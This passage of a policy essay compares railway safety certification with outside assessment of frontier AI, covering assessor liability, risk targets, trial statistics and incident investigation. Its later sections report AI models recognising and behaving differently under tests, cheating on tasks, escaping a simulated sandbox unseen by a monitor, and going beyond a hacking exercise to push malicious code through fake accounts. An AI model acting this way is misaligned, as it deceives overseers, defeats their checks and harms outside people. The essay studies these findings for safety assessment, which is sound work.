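| Capped liability with compulsory insurance | Depends on whether the cap applies to strict liability or negligence | Money is available up to a known amount | Large losses remain unpaid, and a low cap weakens the incentive |
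| Protection for honest findings | It does not pay | Assessors can criticise without fear of lawsuits | May excuse honest carelessness |

A legislature can combine these rules. It could make assessors liable for negligence up to a set amount, require insurance for that amount, and remove the limit if an assessor knowingly ignored a danger.

### Langenbucher's case against strict liability

Some scholars of financial markets favour strict liability for "gatekeepers", such as auditors and credit-rating agencies, whose approval other people rely on. Injured investors are not parties to the contract between the gatekeeper and its client, so those two cannot bargain away the investors' claims. Under strict liability, courts do not have to define reasonable care, and gatekeepers can charge risky clients more.

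Langenbucher argues that this theory already has difficulties in finance and suits AI even less. Gatekeepers often cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones, so they charge everyone for the average risk, which may drive honest clients away. The potential claims may also be uninsurable. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

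The requirements for AI are also unsettled. Accountants broadly agree on what makes an error in a company's accounts material, but AI researchers and lawyers still disagree about terms such as fairness and explainability. An assessor might choose a reasonable test today and learn in court years later that it should have used another. That uncertainty makes lawsuits and insurance expensive, and a cautious assessor may respond by demanding safeguards that cost more than they are worth.

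The public may also expect too much from a certificate. If an assessor tested a model only for bias, customers may still think the assessor approved the whole product. Strict liability would then fall on an assessor who saw only a small part of the system and could not have prevented the harm as cheaply as the developer.

Neither Germany nor the United States made auditors strictly liable to investors after its major accounting scandal. After the collapse of Wirecard, a payments company with fraudulent accounts, Germany raised the limits on the damages auditors can owe their clients and removed those limits for gross negligence, but it gave investors no new right to sue. After Enron collapsed, the United States mainly changed how it supervises auditors.

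Langenbucher would instead rely on disclosure and on rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Assessors would publish their general methods and standards, while a short certificate or score would report each company's result without revealing its secrets. Assessors would need accreditation and independence similar to those of notified bodies. The developer would also need a body, like a board's audit committee, that the assessor could report to without going through management. Transluce's right to take disputes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an early version of this.

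Langenbucher accepts that publication would reduce assessors' competitive advantage and could lock in poor methods too early. A developer could also prepare for a published test, which is one reason an AsBo may keep its detailed strategy from the proposer. Publishing the type of test but not its exact questions would reduce that risk.

The argument succeeds against strict liability, at least until the field has clearer standards, but it is less persuasive against liability for negligence. PIP's implants had valid certificates from a notified body that looked accountable, and patients could not tell from those certificates that the implants lacked the approved gel. Better disclosure might prevent some such cases, but it would not pay for the operations of patients who were still affected.

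### Protection for honest findings

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create "targeted safe harbors", which are legal protections for people who audit AI or research its safety in good faith. An assessor would qualify only if it followed established best practices, and they say the protection must not create a "liability gap".

Assessors need some protection because their work can look like misconduct. To test a model's safeguards, an assessor may have to ask it for cyberattack instructions or break the developer's terms of use. The assessor may then publish a finding that delays a release. If the delay costs the developer $50 million and the finding is wrong, a claim for even a tenth of that would exceed the $2 million fee in the example.

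Broad protection could excuse too much. The auditors who missed the gel might all have acted honestly, but honesty alone should not excuse an assessor that skipped its basic checks. The law could avoid this by protecting criticism more strongly than approval. A developer can publicly answer mistaken criticism and ask the assessor to correct it, whereas the people harmed after a mistaken approval usually never saw the report.

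Brundage and colleagues also ask governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover when governments buy from frontier AI companies. Clear rules would also help assessors. A compulsory insurance scheme would fail if every available policy excluded harm from AI, and after an accident, people might argue for years over whether an ambiguous policy applied.

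### Should a clean report shield the developer?

Supporters of legal protection for certified developers, like that in California's failed SB 813, can argue that it encourages developers to invite outside assessors. Without it, an assessment may not seem worth the risk, since a critical report could become evidence against the developer while a favourable one would bring little benefit.

But a full shield for developers could leave victims with little compensation if the assessor's liability were also limited. If the harm in the example were $5 billion, the developer owed nothing and the assessor owed at most $20 million, victims would recover at most 0.4% of their losses. Weil would give developers no immunity, even if an insurer had verified their safety, and would make such insurers liable for false assessments.

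Connecticut's pilot scheme takes a middle course by giving certificates some weight in court. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, leaves a similar role for an assessor's work. The directive treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. If a victim would have excessive difficulty proving that the product was defective or caused the harm, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and Langenbucher expects good documentation from an assessor to help.

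The directive does not treat the assessor as a manufacturer, so victims can still sue the assessor only under national law. A proposed EU directive on AI liability would not have covered assessors either, and the European Commission withdrew it in October 2025.

Treating a report as evidence suits frontier AI better than treating it as protection from liability, because a court can ask what the assessor examined. A clean report on a developer's own app should count for little if the attacker used a reseller that the assessor never tested, and for even less if the developer hid the reseller from the assessor. A developer that released a model despite a written warning should expect the victims' lawyers to use that warning against it.

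## How does frontier AI differ from a railway as something to assess?

A court can judge whether an assessor was careless only if it knows how safe the system had to be and what evidence could have shown that it was safe enough. Railway engineers have largely settled both points for signalling, but AI developers and their assessors have settled neither.

### A number to aim for

The European specification for train control on the Cambrian lines allowed at most two dangerous failures per billion hours for each train. Engineers can divide a limit like this among the radio, the control computers and the equipment on the train, so each supplier knows what it must demonstrate.

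Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of the rail figure. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, but does not specify how unlikely one must be. The EU's Code of Practice leaves developers to write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The closest proposal is in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which uses a limit of one in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people, but only to illustrate what a safety case might contain. The table compares this limit with the rail figure and two figures that appear in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

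| Field | What the figure measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cambrian train control | Dangerous failures per train | 2 per billion hours |
| US aviation | Failures that would prevent safe flight and landing | 1 per billion flight hours |
| UK nuclear power | Risk of death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Frontier AI (illustration by Buhl and colleagues) | An event that kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in 10 million per year |

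Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A developer might promise stronger safeguards once a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that this phrase lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Two assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed such a threshold. Capability thresholds also concern what a model could do rather than how likely anyone is to suffer harm.

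Risk can be quantified by estimating its components separately. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the US regulator of medical devices considers the chance that a device malfunctions, the chance that a malfunction hurts the patient, and the number of patients exposed. An AI developer could estimate similar quantities but would have little accident data to check them against.

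European transport also has a relative rule, under which a new system may carry no more risk than the existing one. AI developers similarly compare a new model with their own previous model or a competitor's, but these baselines can drift. If every release adds 10% to the risk and the developer accepts each increase as small, ten releases multiply the risk by 2.6. A fixed baseline would reveal the total increase even without an agreed absolute target.

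### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose an assessor tests a system n times and it never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The assessor can then state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the estimated upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 0.16%. At a rate of 0.1%, a model that handles ten million tasks a day would fail 10,000 times a day, so a model that passes every trial may still do a lot of harm.

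This method is far too slow to verify the rail target. It would take 1.5 billion clean hours, or about 170,000 years, to show a rate below two per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 trains running day and night would still need about 170 years.

AI tests are easier to repeat many times, since a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Three million trials without a failure would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million. But the trials have to be independent, and 3,000 rewordings of one request mostly test the same thing. Outside assessors may also be unable to run enough trials. According to Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage cap before finishing a large test.

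Rail engineers count failures per hour of operation, but it is also unclear what the equivalent unit should be for frontier AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts in which the company thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which a model had broken into real systems. After finding a fourth, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, whereas four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because most of those transcripts gave the model no chance to attack anyone. The first pass of the wider search flagged only about 2% of them for a closer look.

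### Evidence from how a model was made

Nobody can test signalling for 1.5 billion hours, so rail assessors also rely on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software. Each safety requirement should correspond to a piece of code and a test, so investigators could trace the Cambrian fault to a missing requirement.

A trained model has no such trail. Its developer chooses the data and the rewards, and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well. No engineer writes the line of code that makes it refuse to help with a cyberattack. An assessor who takes a vertical slice through that hazard can trace it to the training run but cannot check the refusal by reading code.

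The nearest counterpart is evidence about training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that the company has not noticed and that affects their behaviour everywhere. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the processes used to train the current models, and tests of the resulting models. The evidence about the current models' training processes most resembles what a rail assessor would want, but on its own it supports only "somewhat unlikely".

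Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Two independent checks that each miss one flaw in ten would together miss one in a hundred. But if both checks assume that the model behaves in tests as it would in real use, they could both fail because that assumption is wrong. An assessor should therefore ask which assumptions Anthropic's arguments share, as well as how convincing each argument is.

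OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mixture of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulations of real use, and audits by people or systems trying to provoke bad behaviour. Assessors could check the records of this work to see, for example, whether engineers noticed a model earning rewards by cheating and what they changed. Checking these records is closer to auditing a factory than inspecting a train, so someone has to check that people follow the procedures, as with the Fyra.

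Railway engineers can also compare a new signalling system with decades of service by similar ones. Such comparisons are harder for AI because training methods change from one model to the next. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous models. They add that even in established industries there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Rail's target of two failures per billion hours also rests on engineering judgement, so its advantage over AI is smaller than such precise targets suggest.

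### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a brake, an AI model may behave differently when an inspector is watching. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

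In one set of tests before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese account of the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Evaluators may also learn less from written reasoning than they used to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best was on problems that would take about six minutes.

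AISI also told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor still caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

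The 3/n rule holds only if the system behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose a model has 3,000 clean runs but considers in 96% of them whether it is being tested. An assessor who trusted only the other 120 runs could show that the failure rate is below 2.5%, rather than below 0.1%. That limit may be too high, because a model can wonder about a test without changing what it does, or too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an AISI comparison of two older Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

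*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that random testing can reveal little about a model that misbehaves only after a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 test questions, 3,000 random questions have a 3% chance of including it. If they don't include it, a safe model and an unsafe one give identical answers. Under these conditions, any method of estimating a model's risk from its answers will be wrong on average, in the worst case, by at least a fifth of the difference in risk between the two models. The theorem applies to assessors who draw their questions at random, so it is an argument for deliberately searching for triggers.

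How much real models change their behaviour when assessed is still uncertain. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task's instructions saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If the Fable 5.2 ratio held elsewhere, an assessor would have to multiply a measured rate by about five to estimate the rate when the model isn't told it is being measured. But peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from one task built to tempt models into cheating.

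In robot-control tests, *SayDo* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But suspicion did not always make a model more careful. In one episode, a model guessed that passing the test meant following a hazardous instruction to pour a liquid, and it followed the instruction.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction at OpenAI. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. An assessor therefore cannot simply add a safety margin for test awareness, because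 even the direction of the error may vary.

Developers could publish more about how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that, by Anthropic's measure, this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The company published little about whether those choices were safer or by how much. An assessor needs that information to interpret the other results.

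People also change their behaviour in response to inspection. The Fyra's manufacturer offered more work for inspection when the inspectors were away for longer, PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel before auditors arrived, and Volkswagen installed software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions during laboratory tests. Assessors respond by taking evidence from ordinary operation, which for AI means sampling a model's real work, including its work inside the developer before release. This evidence is available only after the model has started working, so it cannot replace every earlier test.

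### Months for an approval, weeks for a model

A European safety authority has up to four months to decide on new trackside signalling after receiving a complete file, and preparing that file can take years. The permanent fix for the Cambrian fault took four and a half years to enter service.

In July 2026, AISI identified dangerous behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 in its tests. By 12 November, outside critics were analysing Anthropic's published evidence on Mythos 5.2. If an authority had received a complete file on Mythos 5 in mid-July and taken its full four months, it would have decided just after a newer version appeared.

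Research on models can become outdated even faster. Four days after writing that models often keep cheating when they are obviously being tested, peralice got the opposite result from Fable 5.2. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks.

A slower process would not necessarily be better. The Fyra was five years late, and its certifier still visited the factory only about once a year. Railways keep their workload manageable by sending only significant changes to an AsBo, and AI assessors could likewise reuse evidence about parts of a system that have not changed. Buhl and colleagues' example of a safety case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompts and supporting software, and for some further training. The developer must write a new case once the model exceeds that margin. This would work well for small updates, but a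 newly trained model may behave differently even if its safeguards are the same.

### One company in several roles

On a railway, the manufacturer, the infrastructure manager and the train operator are usually separate companies, and each has reasons to notice the others' mistakes. The driver who reported the missing speed limits in Wales worked for a train operator, not for the supplier of the signalling. A frontier AI developer often designs a model, runs the service and uses the model heavily in its own work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes this blurring of roles as an obstacle to deciding who is responsible for what. Having one company in several roles also leaves an assessor with fewer informed outsiders to question.

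The field of rail assessment is small, and that of AI assessment is even smaller and more closely connected. Staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, helped write the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, a leading plan for how such work should be done. Their knowledge makes the plan more practical, but few experts remain who could review it without a stake in the field.

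A mistake by one supplier can also spread. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, whose test environments should have had no internet connection but did.

Some tests are too expensive for a small firm. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. He would have to bid for them against the Russian and North Korean governments.

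Secrecy makes it harder for one assessor to learn from another. In its December results, AISI identified a model only by the code name DERWENT, without naming the developer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal report for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight".

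Railway suppliers have secrets too, and their assessors sign confidentiality agreements. A law could fairly quickly give AI assessors a similar right to see confidential evidence, but training enough people to interpret that evidence would take much longer.

### Who investigates when a model goes wrong?

A rail accident usually happens in one place, and a standing public body investigates it. In the UK this is RAIB, which works independently of the police, the safety authority and the industry. For the Cambrian investigation, the signalling supplier built a replica of the control centre's system in a French laboratory so that engineers could try to reproduce the failure. Norway's accident investigators also helped RAIB. RAIB's reports distinguish "probable" causes from "possible" ones, with a published definition of each.

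AI incidents have no such investigator. In July 2026, AISI tested Mythos 5 with a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately allowed it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

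AISI paused its riskiest tests and published an account of what had happened. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the remedies, including tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of tests. AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Later that month, on the same day, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the model's behaviour. This was unusually open, but AISI was investigating its own test and Anthropic was investigating its own model. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems, has since become one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. By contrast, RAIB could criticise the supplier, the client and the assessor in Wales without needing future access from any of them.

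An investigator of AI incidents would need the right to demand evidence, and developers would have to preserve it. In Wales, staff deleted the database that probably caused the failure, so RAIB could not confirm its explanation. For an AI incident, the evidence would include the exact version of the model, its instructions and tools, and complete logs. With these, an investigator could restart the model from just before it went wrong and run it hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a train crash.

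An outsider's questions can also improve a company's own search. Anthropic's first scan missed the transcripts that contained its fourth incident, and the company found them while gathering material for METR. The EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act provide for reports of serious incidents, but neither creates a permanent body whose only job is to explain those incidents.

Harm from AI may also be harder to see. A flaw in a popular model reaches every customer at once, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a model was used. Investigators would therefore have to study near misses, as RAIB did after an incident in Wales in which nobody was hurt. Near misses matter even more for AI because the worst accidents researchers fear might leave no chance to apply the lessons.

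### Rules about people and rules about engineering

Many of the lessons from rail certification do not depend on how signalling works. These include lessons about engineers who assess their own designs, narrow remits, repeat business, and authorities that never check the certifiers they trust. Such lessons matter more for AI than for rail, because the technical evidence for AI is weaker and more is left to the assessor's judgement.

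Other rules, such as the duty to accept an earlier AsBo's report, depend on competent assessors reaching similar conclusions about a system that stays much the same. If AI regulators copied these rules now, a mistaken finding could protect a model from further examination while its behaviour and the best tests for it were changing. It is also too early to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to AI, since nobody knows which training practices would justify a claim to SIL 4.

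Financial audit is the strongest candidate for a closer model than rail certification, and Brundage and colleagues draw on it heavily. A company's accounts change daily, as an AI developer's systems do, and its auditor reports on the whole company every year. The auditor samples confidential records, allows for the possibility that managers are lying, and publishes a conclusion that investors can use without seeing the records. In the United States, a separate body inspects the auditors. This suits a secretive, fast-moving developer better than a process designed for one railway line at a time. But an auditor judges whether a company has described its finances fairly, and a company that takes reckless risks can still receive a clean opinion. A developer could likewise describe a dangerous model accurately, and someone would still have to judge whether it was safe enough to use.
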